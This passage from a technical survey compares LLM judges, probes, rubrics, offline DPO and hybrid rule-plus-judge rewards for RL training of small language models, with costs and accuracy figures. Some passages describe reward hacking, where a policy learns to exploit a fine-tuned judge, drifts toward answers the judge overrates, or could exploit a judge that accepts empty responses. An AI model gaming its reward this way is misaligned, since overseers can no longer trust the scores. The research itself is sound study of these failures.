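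When a provider runs the judge, the provider's limit on calls per second can determine how long training takes. In *Silence the Judge*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models with a GPT-4o judge, which they limited to two calls per second to imitate scarce resources. They compared the judge with a rule and with their own reward, which needs neither a judge nor an answer key. Their reward is higher for responses whose hidden state, taken from the policy at the last token, is close to the centre of the group. This method assumes that correct answers cluster and wrong ones scatter. The table shows the minutes needed for one pass through the training set.

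| Policy | Training set | Rule | Clustering reward | GPT-4o judge | Judge ÷ rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 435 | 431 | 768 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GSM8K | 489 | 492 | 1,033 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 651 | 658 | 1,412 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | MATH | 723 | 719 | 1,224 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 814 | 812 | 1,608 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 1,085 | 1,081 | 2,357 | 2.2 |

Zhang and colleagues report that their method is twice as fast as using a judge. The rule was just as fast, so the gain comes from removing the judge, not from the clustering. They also attribute 58% to 63% of the training time to waiting for the judge, but the differences between the judge and the rule in the table are only 41% to 54%.

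The call limit explains only part of the delay. The GSM8K runs used 2,000 problems with eight rollouts each, and 16,000 verdicts at two per second take at least 133 minutes. The judge added 334 minutes for the smallest policy and 760 for the largest. The rest is presumably the time GPT-4o took to reply. Reply time matters more when each step has only one prompt and the policy must wait for its eight verdicts before continuing. It is unclear why the delay grew with policy size, since the number of verdicts was the same.

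A rubric makes a call limit much more restrictive. At two calls per second, the 4,100 calls in one of Plesner and colleagues' training steps would take 34 minutes, and grading alone would take 57 hours over a 100-step run.

Judging can also take up most of the training time even when the judge is fast. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to answer questions about heart disease. Its 14 billion parameters put it above the small range, but they updated only a small set of added weights, and the whole policy fitted on one workstation GPU. Each step had one prompt with six rollouts. The judge, GPT-oss 120B, graded each rollout on 4 to 25 criteria, with a separate call for each criterion, so a step needed 24 to 150 calls.

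A training run took about 26 hours, or roughly 94 seconds per step. Ahmadi and colleagues report that judging took most of this time, while updating the model was quick. They had already moved the judge to a remote service chosen for its speed, and they expected grading on their own hardware to make the runs impractically long. During training, the workstation GPU drew an average of 200 to 300 watts out of a possible 600. It may often have been waiting for grades, although generating text can also leave a GPU well below its maximum power. Sending the whole rubric in one call would have reduced the calls to six per step.

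### Comparing rollouts with one another

The formula above is for pointwise judging, where the judge grades each response alone. A judge can instead compare responses to the same prompt to determine which is better. This suits GRPO, which uses only the relative differences within a group, but it changes how the number of calls grows with group size.

If the judge compares every possible pair, a group of K rollouts needs K(K − 1)/2 calls, or 28 for eight rollouts. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number with knockout tournaments. A program pairs the eight rollouts at random, and the judge picks a winner from each pair. The judge then compares the four winners in two pairs, and the last two in a final. Each tournament takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 calls, or K − 1 in general. A rollout earns one point per win, and repeating the tournament with new random pairings makes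 its total depend less on which opponents it was given.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained to write long research answers, with a 72-billion-parameter model as the judge. The table gives the number of judge calls per prompt and the time taken by the first 600 training steps, about one pass through the training data. The third column gives the number of responses the judge has to read, which can exceed the number of calls because a comparison involves two responses.

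| Scheme | Calls per prompt | Responses read | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 8 | 8 | 11.5 hours |
| One tournament | 7 | 14 | 59.7 hours |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 28 | 62.9 hours |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 42 | 67.8 hours |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 56 | 73.1 hours |
| All pairs | 28 | 56 | 88.6 hours |

Three tournaments needed 25% fewer judge calls and took 23.5% less time than comparing all pairs. The saving grows with group size. With 16 rollouts, three tournaments need 45 calls instead of 120.

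The number of calls explains little of the difference in training time between pointwise judging and the other schemes. One tournament needed fewer calls than pointwise judging but took five times as long, while going from one tournament to four added 21 calls per prompt and only 13 hours. The pointwise row averages five methods, and the three that graded each of the five to seven criteria separately would have needed 40 to 56 calls per prompt, not 8. That makes the short training time of pointwise judging even harder to explain.

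Waiting between rounds can't be the main cause either, because comparing all pairs involves no rounds and took the longest. The policies trained by comparison may have written longer answers or searched the web more often, which would slow down both the policy and the judge. Yang and colleagues ran each configuration once, so some of the difference may also come from how busy their machines were. A developer could predict training time better by timing a few steps than by counting calls.

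### Why the burden is heavier for a small policy

The compute needed to run a judge depends on the judge's size and the length of the responses, but not on the size of the policy. Training a smaller policy takes less compute, so the judge accounts for a larger share of the total.

A common estimate is that a model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to process or write a token, and about six to learn from one. A policy with N parameters therefore uses about 8N operations for each token of a response, and a judge with M parameters uses 2M to read that token once. The ratio is:

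judge computation ÷ policy computation = M ÷ 4N

For a 72-billion-parameter judge, the ratio is about 2.6 when the policy has 7 billion parameters and 36 when it has 0.5 billion. If the judge reads the response once for each of ten criteria, both ratios are ten times as large, unless the system stores and reuses the judge's computation for the shared text. The ratio of running times is usually smaller, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time. If a judge uses only some of its parameters for each token, M counts only those. Gemma 4 26B uses about 4 billion, which is one reason it takes relatively little compute to run.

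Plesner and colleagues' figures show the same pattern. They estimate that training takes about 12 GPU-hours for the 1.7-billion-parameter policy, 18 for the 4-billion one and 24 for the 8-billion one. Grading with Gemma 4 26B on an H100 would add about 14 hours to each run, more than doubling the computation for the smallest policy but increasing it by only 57% for the largest.

These training times are probably too low. By these estimates, the 46 completed runs would total about 920 GPU-hours, but the researchers logged about 11,300. The logged figure includes incomplete runs and idle GPUs, but these may not account for the whole difference. If training takes longer than estimated, the judge's share is smaller at every policy size, though still largest for the smallest.

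An expensive judge can cost far more than the training. At $3 per GPU-hour, the 12 GPU-hours used to train the smallest policy would cost $36, while grades from Opus would cost about $12,800. Even if training took ten times as long, the grades would cost about 35 times as much as the training.

Zhang and colleagues' results don't fit this pattern, since their judge slowed the smallest policy the least. Their measurements mostly reflect time spent waiting for a remote service, not computation, and are hard to compare across policy sizes because the delay grew for unexplained reasons.

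Developers of small policies can avoid much of this computation by choosing a small judge. Xie and colleagues' probe gets its verdict from a 1.7-billion-parameter model that doesn't have to generate any text. By the formula above, processing a response once with that model takes about a quarter of the computation needed to train a policy of the same size on the response.

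## Paying for judgements once and reusing them

A developer can pay for expensive judgements before training starts and then grade every rollout with a cheaper method. The simplest way to reuse a verdict is to save it and look it up when the same response appears again. *DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) saved its judge's verdicts this way while training a 7-billion-parameter fact-checker, so a restarted run didn't have to repeat old calls. But a policy that samples long responses rarely writes the same one twice, so the developer has to store something more general than verdicts to grade new responses.

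| Stored before training | What each rollout still costs |
|---|---|
| A reference answer for each prompt | One comparison by a rule or a small judge |
| A rubric for each prompt | One judge verdict per criterion |
| A small judge trained on labelled responses | One pass through the small judge per criterion |
| A fixed set of judged responses | Nothing, because the policy learns from the stored responses |

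### Reference answers and rubrics

An answer key is the most familiar kind of stored judgement. A person or a strong model works out each answer once, and grading a response then only requires comparing it with the key.

The stored reference can also be something simpler than an answer. Roy Dipta and colleagues trained their policy to break a claim into questions, answer them from a document and decide whether the document supports the claim. Before training, GPT-5 mini wrote its own questions for each claim. One of the rewards compares the policy's number of questions, n, with GPT-5 mini's number, n*:

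reward = max(0, 1 − |n/n* − 1|)

If GPT-5 mini wrote four questions, the policy gets a reward of 1 for writing four, 0.75 for three and 0 for eight. A program computes this reward, so reusing GPT-5 mini's work costs almost nothing.

When correct answers vary in wording, the developer can also train a classifier in advance to compare them better. The classifier in *BERT-as-a-Judge* took about 20 GPU-hours to train on a million labels. A version trained on 100,000 labels took 2 GPU-hours and was about as accurate on multiple-choice and mathematics questions. Once trained, the classifier grades an answer in about 0.2 seconds on a laptop processor. The paper tests it only for evaluating finished models, not as a reward.

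A stored rubric saves less, because a judge still has to apply it to every rollout. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write rubrics for 2,000 prompts from the points of view of a user, a domain expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. GPT-4o wrote three to seven weighted criteria from each point of view, and a program removed exact duplicates. A cheaper model, GPT-oss 120B, then graded the rollouts.

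Writing one rubric takes about six model calls, one for a sample response and five for the criteria. The rubric has 15 to 35 criteria before duplicates are removed. At one criterion per call, grading a group of eight rollouts takes 120 to 280 calls each time the prompt comes up. So most calls still happen during training, though they go to a cheaper model.

Training with these rubrics raised Qwen2.5-3B from 57.8 to 63.7 on BiGGen Bench, a set of open-ended tasks, and from 25.6 to 32.1 on difficult medical questions. Training with rubrics written from a single point of view raised it to 62.0 and 28.7. Some of the difference may come from having more criteria. Fu and colleagues found that, on fixed responses, rubrics from five points of view also beat rubrics from five repetitions of a single one, but they didn't include that control in the training runs.

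### A probe as the reward

Training a small judge on an expensive judge's labels greatly reduces the recurring cost. Xie and colleagues tested this with the probe that reads a verdict from Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states. GPT-4o labelled 500 responses to science questions, giving 3,766 verdicts on individual criteria for about $2.43. The researchers fitted the probe on 450 of the responses and used the other 50 to choose its settings.

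They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 1,600 science questions, using the probe as the reward. Each step used eight questions with four rollouts per question. For comparison, they trained the same model with written verdicts from Qwen3-8B as the reward and kept everything else fixed. After 800 steps, GPT-4o graded both policies on 100 questions held back from training.

| | No training | 1.7B probe | 8B written verdicts | Written verdicts ÷ probe |
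|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric score | 0.232 | 0.643 | 0.594 | |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.170–0.301 | 0.573–0.708 | 0.523–0.662 | |
| Total judge time | | 2.33 hours | 24.98 hours | 10.7 |
| Elapsed time | | 8 h 52 min | 11 h 12 min | 1.26 |

The probe cut judge time by almost 23 hours but elapsed time by only 2 hours and 20 minutes, because many judge calls ran at once and the rest of the training required the same work with either judge. The probe took less judge time partly because its model has about a fifth as many parameters as the other judge's and partly because it doesn't have to write a verdict.

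By step 800, the policy had produced 25,600 rollouts, which needed roughly 193,000 verdicts, each on one criterion. The probe replaced about 50 times as many GPT-4o verdicts as it was trained on. At the same price per response, grading every rollout with GPT-4o would have cost about $124. That is affordable for one run, but every run would incur it again, and training would have to wait for a remote service.

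Training with the probe improved the policy. In a blind comparison on 100 questions, a person preferred the trained policy's response on 72 and the untrained policy's on 6. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions, rose from 33.5% to 38.8%.

The evidence that the probe is a better reward than the written verdicts is weaker. The confidence intervals overlap, and each result comes from one training run. GPT-4o supplied both the probe's labels and the final scores, so the probe-trained policy may have benefited from learning GPT-4o's preferences. The blind comparison didn't include the policy trained on written verdicts. Policies trained with probes on the other three Qwen3 sizes scored 0.506 to 0.588, below the policy trained on written verdicts.

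Xie and colleagues didn't train a policy on live GPT-4o verdicts, so their experiment can't show how much replacing GPT-4o with a probe reduces quality.

### When small judges pay for themselves

Roy Dipta and colleagues compared a large judge with small judges trained on its labels. Their normal judge was Qwen3-32B, which checked, for example, whether the document could answer each of the policy's questions. They replaced it with eight classifiers, one for each kind of check, built on a shared text encoder with about 400 million parameters. Each classifier learned from 1,200 to 250,000 of Qwen3-32B's earlier verdicts.

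| | 32B judge | Small judges |
|---|---|---|
| Training the judges, once | None | 24 GPU-hours |
| Each policy run | 240 GPU-hours | 48 GPU-hours |
| Elapsed time per run | 120 hours | 48 hours |
| Accuracy on nine familiar benchmarks | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy on CoverBench (unfamiliar) | 62.5% | 61.0% |
| Accuracy on LLM-AggreFact (unfamiliar) | 77.0% | 76.4% |

The small judges cut elapsed time by 60%, a much larger reduction than in the science experiment. The 32-billion-parameter judge occupied its own GPU and accounted for most of the training cost, while the classifiers shared one GPU with the policy.

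The policy scored 83.7% before training, 86.3% after training with the large judge, and 85.8% after training with the small judges. Using the small judges therefore lost 0.5 points, about a fifth of the 2.6-point gain. Differences of this size can arise by chance between runs, so the true loss could be smaller or larger. The policy also earned rule-based rewards for the correct verdict and format, which may have limited the harm from the small judges' mistakes.

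For K runs, the small judges take 24 + 48K GPU-hours and the large judge takes 240K. One run takes 72 GPU-hours instead of 240, and five runs take 264 instead of 1,200. Training the classifiers takes 24 GPU-hours and each run then saves 192, so the savings match the training time after an eighth of a run.

These sums leave out the cost of the labels, which came from earlier calls to the large judge. A developer who has no such labels could do one full run with the large judge, keep its verdicts and train the classifiers on them. If one run provides enough labels, the totals are:

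| Policy runs | 32B judge throughout | Small judges, labels already available | First run with the 32B judge, then small judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 72 | 240 |
| 2 | 480 | 120 | 312 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 264 | 456 |

The method then saves nothing on a single run but 62% over five runs. Developers often need several runs to compare settings or random seeds, so this saving is realistic.

### Training directly on judged responses

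A developer can also do all the grading before training. The starting model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge scores them once, and the policy learns from this fixed set. This is called offline training. Methods such as GRPO are called online because they keep generating and grading new responses during training.

The simplest offline method is supervised fine-tuning on the best responses. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) also learns from the bad ones. It uses pairs of a preferred response A and a rejected response B, and minimises:

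loss = −log σ(β × (Δ(A) − Δ(B)))

Δ(A) = log(policy's probability of A ÷ starting model's probability of A)

Δ(B) has the same form, and β is a constant that sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. Before training, both Δ values are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the policy makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

*OffSeeker* (2026) applied DPO to a research agent. A strong language model scored several of the agent's attempts at each task on logic, factual correctness and overall quality. Pairing each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst gave four pairs per task, or about 21,000 in total.

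Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared offline and online training on Llama-3.1-8B and also tested versions of DPO that generated new responses at intervals. Math-Verify graded the mathematics answers, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model graded responses to open-ended requests. The table gives accuracy on 500 MATH problems and the win rate on AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 judge compares responses to general requests.

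| Training | Model that writes the responses | MATH | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO | Starting model | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO | Policy, updated every 100 steps | 58.9% | Unstable |
| DPO | Policy, updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO | Policy, updated every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | Policy, updated every step | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Offline DPO achieved 59% of GRPO's gain on mathematics and 54% of its gain on AlpacaEval. Online DPO did at least as well as GRPO on both, so the offline method falls short because its responses are old, not because of the DPO formula. The stored pairs show mistakes that the starting model made, and once the policy stops making them, it has little left to learn from the pairs.

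For mathematics, updating the response-writing model every 100 steps was enough. This doesn't reduce the number of judgements, because the new responses need grades too. But the judge can grade 100 steps' worth of responses in parallel, and the policy doesn't have to wait for it at every step.

Offline training is more competitive for the smallest models. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K with a variant of GRPO reached 32.5% accuracy. The best offline methods scored slightly higher with about 1/46 of the compute. At 1.5 billion parameters, the GRPO variant reached 58.0% and supervised fine-tuning 54.4%, but the GRPO run took about six times as long. The paper attributes the reversal to the larger model producing enough correct solutions to learn from. This fits how GRPO works, since the model learns nothing from a group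 of answers if none is accepted.

*Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two ways of training on stored responses, without an online run. Supervised fine-tuning made a 7-billion-parameter model worse at competition-level programming problems. Using the responses' scores as GRPO-style advantages raised the share of problems the model solved on the first attempt by 88% relative to its starting level.

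The same advantages didn't help a 0.5-billion-parameter model. It improved on easier problems only when the researchers changed the range of the weights from between −1 and 1 to between 0.37 and 2.72, but the change made it worse on MBPP, the set of short Python problems. Every weight in the second range is positive, so the model imitates all the stored responses, some more strongly than others. Very small models may learn more easily from this than from negative examples, but one mixed result isn't enough to establish that.

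### How stored judgements go out of date

Stored labels describe old responses, but the policy's responses change during training. A reference answer stays correct whatever the policy writes, but a small judge may have learned patterns that hold only for the responses in its training set.

The macro-F1 of Xie and colleagues' probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.835 to 0.741 on a larger test set that added responses from two other models. Half of that set was still the original responses, so the drop understates how much worse the probe did on the new ones. The probe agreed with GPT-4o on 84% of the original decisions and 75% of all decisions in the larger set, which implies about 65% agreement on the new responses. By the same calculation, the agreement of the model's written verdicts with GPT-4o fell from 59% to about 46%, so the new responses were harder to grade by either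 method.

Performance fell less when the subject changed. The researchers fitted one probe on science rubrics and another on medical rubrics, then measured each probe's macro-F1 on both subjects.

| Probe fitted on | Science test | Medical test |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.754 | 0.718 |
| Medicine | 0.702 | 0.782 |

Using a probe from the other subject lowered performance by 0.05 to 0.06. These probes were trained on fewer questions than the one above, so the two tests aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a probe that works on a new subject can still fail on a new model's responses.

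The classifier in *BERT-as-a-Judge* generalized much better. Leaving a model's responses out of its training data lowered its accuracy on them by at most 3 points. It compares each response with a reference answer, which depends less on the writer's style than judging a rubric criterion does. It was also trained on responses from dozens of models, while the probe's came from only two sources. Collecting labels on responses from several models might therefore keep a probe accurate for longer.

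Neither test used responses from a policy being trained against the judge. Training may change the responses less than switching to another model family would, but it pushes the policy towards responses that the judge overrates. At step 800 of the science run, the probe gave a sample of 32 rollouts an average reward of 0.91, while GPT-4o gave the same policy 0.64 on the test questions. The questions differed, so the gap isn't an exact measure of the probe's error. For the policy trained on written verdicts, the corresponding figures were closer, at 0.71 and 0.59.

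Rubrics can go out of date even if every verdict remains correct. *EvoRubrics* (2026) notes that a fixed rubric can be too strict for an untrained policy, which fails nearly all the criteria, and too easy later, when most responses meet them all. In both cases, the rollouts in a group get similar scores. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) addresses this problem by training the rubric-writing model alongside the policy.

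*RARE* (2026) measured the effect of revising a rubric once. Training continued from the same partly trained policies with either the old rubric or the revised one. The revised rubric led by 0.12 points after 5 steps and by 0.79 after 20. This gain is small and covers only a short period, but it was still growing.

Xie and colleagues expect a probe to need no new labels for further runs with the same kind of questions and rubrics, but say it may need them if the subject or rubric format changes substantially. Their results with other models' responses suggest that a developer should also check the probe after switching to a different policy. During a run, the developer can have the expensive judge grade a small sample of current rollouts and compare its verdicts with the probe's. If agreement has fallen, the developer can add the new verdicts to the training set and refit the probe.

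GPT-4o's labels cost about half a cent per response, so checking 50 rollouts this way every 100 steps would add about $2 to an 800-step run. In Roy Dipta and colleagues' setting, training new classifiers before each of five runs would bring the total to 360 GPU-hours plus the cost of new labels, compared with 1,200 GPU-hours for the large judge.

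## Rewards that combine a rule with a judge

A developer who has an answer key and a small judge can use both in the same training run. A mathematical rule almost never accepts a wrong answer, while a judge can recognise correct answers that the rule can't parse. Researchers have combined the two in three ways, which differ in when the judge's verdict counts.

### Sending the rule's rejections to a judge

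Huang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both use this procedure:

1. The rule compares each rollout with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 to every rollout it accepts.
2. The judge compares each rejected answer with the key.
3. A rejected rollout gets a reward of 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not.

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 responses, 400 of them correct, and the rule accepts 86% of the correct ones and no wrong ones. The rule then accepts 344 responses, and the other 656, including 56 correct ones, go to the judge. This requires about a third fewer judge calls than judging every response.

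The table compares two 1.5-billion-parameter judges that Huang and colleagues tested on rejected answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was not trained to verify, had a recall of 49% and accepted about 5% of the wrong answers. The judge trained to verify, general-verifier, had a recall of 86% and accepted about 2% of them. The acceptance rates are inferred from the judges' precision. The last row applies the earlier formula for standard GRPO with random errors.

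| | Rule alone | Rule, then untrained judge | Rule, then general-verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge calls | 0 | 656 | 656 |
| Correct answers recovered | 0 | 27 | 48 |
| Wrong answers let in | 0 | 30 | 12 |
| Overall recall | 86% | 93% | 98% |
| Overall precision | 100% | 93% | 97% |
| J | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Learning signal left | 89% | 88% | 96% |

The untrained judge lets in more wrong answers than it recovers correct ones, so the learning signal hardly changes. In general, adding a judge to a rule that accepts no wrong answers raises J only if:

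judge's false-positive rate < rule's false-negative rate × judge's recall

Here the right-hand side is 14% × 49%, or 6.9%, just above the judge's 5%. If the rule already accepted 95% of correct answers, the right-hand side would be 2.5%, and the same judge would lower J. This is often the case when a small model trains on school arithmetic, because its answers are mostly plain numbers.

A weak policy also benefits less. If only 100 of the 1,000 responses are correct, the judge checks 914 of them. The untrained judge recovers 7 correct answers but accepts 45 wrong ones, which cuts the remaining signal from 92% to 76%. Even general-verifier lowers it to 90%. These figures assume random errors, and a judge could still help if the correct answers it recovers are mostly on problems where the rule rejects every rollout.

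### What the judge added in training

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems, using Math-Verify as the rule and the untrained judge from the table. The policy averaged 41.0 on six mathematics benchmarks before training, 55.0 after training with the rule alone, and 57.3 with the combination. The judge added 25.7% to the training time, but training longer with the rule alone didn't match the combination's score. On general science questions, where the rule misses more than half of the correct answers, the combination scored 3.6 points higher than the rule alone.

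The 2.3-point gain in mathematics is surprisingly large. On DeepScaleR, Math-Verify already accepts about 94% of correct answers, and by the formula above the judge would raise J by only about 0.01. Those rates were measured on a stronger model's responses and may differ for the policy's responses. The scores also come from each run's best checkpoint, so part of the gain may be due to chance.

Another possible explanation is that the recovered answers matter out of proportion to their number. Xu and colleagues found that, early in training on difficult problems, their rule rejected every rollout for 50% of prompts, while the language models they used as labellers did so for 35%. A prompt gives no training signal when all its rollouts are rejected, so recovering even one answer can make that prompt useful.

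Xu and colleagues made their own judge, TinyV, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 159,000 labelled examples. These included real rejections by the rule and rewritten answers from a larger model, with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. The team trained two policies on 5,000 problems for which the rule had rejected correct answers.

| Policy and reward | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | OlympiadBench | Average |
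|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rule | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rule and TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rule | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rule and TinyV | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |

TinyV raised the averages by 2.6 and 2.8 points, but the gains were concentrated in HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems chosen because rules tend to reject correct answers to them. Without that set, the average gain is 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some of the gain on the other three tests may be hidden, because Xu and colleagues graded them with the same rule that TinyV was meant to correct, and training with TinyV does less to reward writing answers in a form the rule accepts.

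TinyV added only about 6% to the time per step, probably because it outputs a single word, whereas Huang and colleagues' judge reasons first. Xu and colleagues also trained a version that reasons before giving its verdict. It gave similar accuracy, but training took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7.

### Ranking responses within the rule's verdicts

TinyV and Huang and colleagues' judge return only yes or no, so a group in which both graders reject everything still gives no signal. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, use a reward model's continuous scores instead. Their method, HERO, works as follows:

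1. The rule divides a group's rollouts into accepted and rejected.
2. A reward model scores every rollout.
3. A program rescales the scores separately on each side, so that rejected rollouts get rewards between −α and α and accepted ones get rewards between 1 − β and 1 + β.

On each side, the lowest score maps to the bottom of that side's range, the highest maps to the top, and the others are spaced proportionally between them. As long as α + β is below 1, every accepted rollout gets a higher reward than every rejected one. The example uses α = β = 0.05, the setting for problems that are easy to check.

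| Rollout | Rule | Reward-model score | HERO reward | Advantage, rule alone | Advantage, HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accepts | 6 | 1.05 | +1.22 | +1.32 |
| B | Accepts | 2 | 0.95 | +1.22 | +1.12 |
| C | Rejects | 4 | 0.05 | −0.82 | −0.71 |
| D | Rejects | 1 | −0.01 | −0.82 | −0.83 |
| E | Rejects | −1 | −0.05 | −0.82 | −0.91 |

Rollout C has a higher score than B but still gets a negative advantage. With a weighted sum of the two graders' outputs, a rejected response could get a higher reward than an accepted one if its score were high enough. Tao and colleagues tried three such sums, and none did clearly better than the rule alone.

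The rule is also a better grader than the reward model, AceMath-7B-RM. On 750 responses to HardVerify-Math problems, the rule accepted 68.4% of the correct answers and no wrong ones, for a J of 0.68. The reward model had a J between 0.44 and 0.51, depending on the cut-off. At the lowest cut-off, it accepted 46.4% of the wrong answers, far more than the 2.0% that El Mansouri and colleagues measured on artificially altered GSM8K solutions.

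Tao and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Base a short round of supervised fine-tuning, then trained it on 2,000 problems that were easy for a rule to check, 2,000 that were hard to check, or 1,000 of each. They tested it on four benchmarks with easily checked answers and two without, and used GPT-4o to grade those two.

| Training problems | Easy tests: reward model | Easy tests: rule | Easy tests: HERO | Hard tests: reward model | Hard tests: rule | Hard tests: HERO |
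|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Half of each | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

HERO had the highest average in every row and in all three settings for OctoThinker-8B, a weaker policy, where it beat the rule by 2.5 to 6.4 points on the easy tests. After training on hard-to-check problems with the rule alone, Qwen3-4B scored slightly below the 48.2 it had before reinforcement learning. Tao and colleagues explain that the rule rarely accepted any answers to these problems, so many groups gave no signal. HERO beat the rule by 9.4 points in that setting but the reward model by only 1.7, so most of the useful signal probably came from the reward model.

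Ranking the rejected responses helped more than ranking the accepted ones. With easy-to-check training problems, accuracy on HardVerify-Math was 62.2% with neither group ranked, 65.2% with only the accepted responses ranked, 68.4% with only the rejected ones ranked, and 73.2% with both. The reported results use the ranges that scored best on these same tests, which may inflate them a little.

HERO also multiplies a prompt's rewards by a weight that grows with the spread of the reward model's scores. Adding the weight raised accuracy on HardVerify-Math from 69.4% to 73.2%, a difference of nine or ten problems. However, standard GRPO would cancel this weight because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The weight can only have an effect if training skips that division or applies the weight to the advantages.

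The same division affects how much the reward model can influence training. If the rule rejected all five rollouts in the example, their HERO rewards would lie between −0.05 and 0.05. Standard GRPO would enlarge these differences and give rollout A an advantage of +1.49, more than it got when the rule accepted it. Unless training omits the division, a small α limits the reward model's influence only in groups where the rule accepts at least one rollout.

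### Consulting a model only when every rollout fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) gives the model a narrower role. It uses a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of the whole response.

1. The rule grades the group.
2. If it accepts some rollouts and rejects others, training uses ordinary GRPO with the rule's rewards.
3. If it accepts all of them, the group gives no signal, as usual.
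4. If it rejects all of them, the process reward model scores every step, and the program turns these scores into a separate advantage for each step.

A step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps in the same rollout. The program subtracts the average credit of all steps in the group and divides by the standard deviation. Take a group of two failed rollouts:

| Rollout and step | Score | Credit | Advantage |
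|---|---|---|---|
| First rollout, step 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | +0.22 |
| First rollout, step 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.43 |
| Second rollout, step 1 | 0.6 | 1.8 | +1.50 |
| Second rollout, step 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | +0.40 |
| Second rollout, step 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.70 |

The first rollout's good opening gets little credit because the next step is bad. But the second rollout's three steps get very different advantages despite having equal scores, because the formula adds up more scores for earlier steps. If scores are positive, it also favours the opening steps of long responses.

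Agrawal and colleagues proved that the advantages don't change if a habit of the policy shifts or rescales every credit in the group by the same amount. This rules out only a narrow form of reward hacking. A phrase that raised every step's score by 0.1 would still change the advantages, because it would add 0.3 to the credit of a step with two more to follow and only 0.1 to that of a final step.

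Gupta and Joshi trained Qwen2.5 policies and report that VeriGate improved average accuracy on six benchmarks by about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and about 12% for the 7-billion-parameter model. They also report that VeriGate avoided the reward hacking that occurred when the process reward model supplied the whole reward.

Training needs the process reward model more often when the problems are harder. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy failed in every rollout on 45.6% of MATH prompts before training and on 39.9% after one pass of ordinary GRPO. On the harder DAPO-MATH set, the figures were 82.9% and 78.2%, so the process reward model would supply most of the signal there. However, Agrawal and colleagues found that its scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH but were low for many correct DAPO-MATH solutions.

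### What the combination cannot do

Sending rejections to a judge can't lower the false-positive rate, because neither grader can overrule an acceptance by the other:

overall false-positive rate = rule's rate + (1 − rule's rate) × judge's rate

The result is never below the judge's rate on the answers it reviews. Requiring both graders to accept an answer would catch some wrong programs that pass weak unit tests, but it would not recover correct answers that the rule rejects.

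The judge's false-positive rate can also rise during training, because the judge receives any answer the rule can't match, even if it isn't mathematics, and the policy can shift toward answers the judge wrongly accepts. Huang and colleagues' untrained judge accepted about 2% of the wrong DeepScaleR answers in their ordinary test, but 24% of answers that were empty or a stray symbol such as a single brace. Their policy didn't exploit this weakness, though it did learn to exploit a fine-tuned version of the same judge. Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues don't report TinyV's false-positive rate.

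When a group contains an accepted answer, HERO gives a rejected response that fools the reward model at most 0.05 and the accepted answer at least 0.95. A yes-or-no judge that was fooled would give both 1. VeriGate ignores its process reward model in such a group. When the rule rejects every rollout, however, neither method has an accepted answer to rank above a response that fools the reward model, and the rewards differ only by the reward model's scores. Tao and colleagues found that during training, AceMath-7B-RM scored an accepted response above a rejected one 79% of the time on average. That test needs groups with both kinds of response, so it can't measure the reward model's accuracy when every response is rejected.

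## Whether a more accurate judge trains a better model

Among reasonably good judges, accuracy only weakly predicts which one trains the best policy. Experiments with very poor judges, however, suggest that a judge's accuracy can limit what training achieves, because the policy learns only from its rewards.

### Evidence that poor judges limit training

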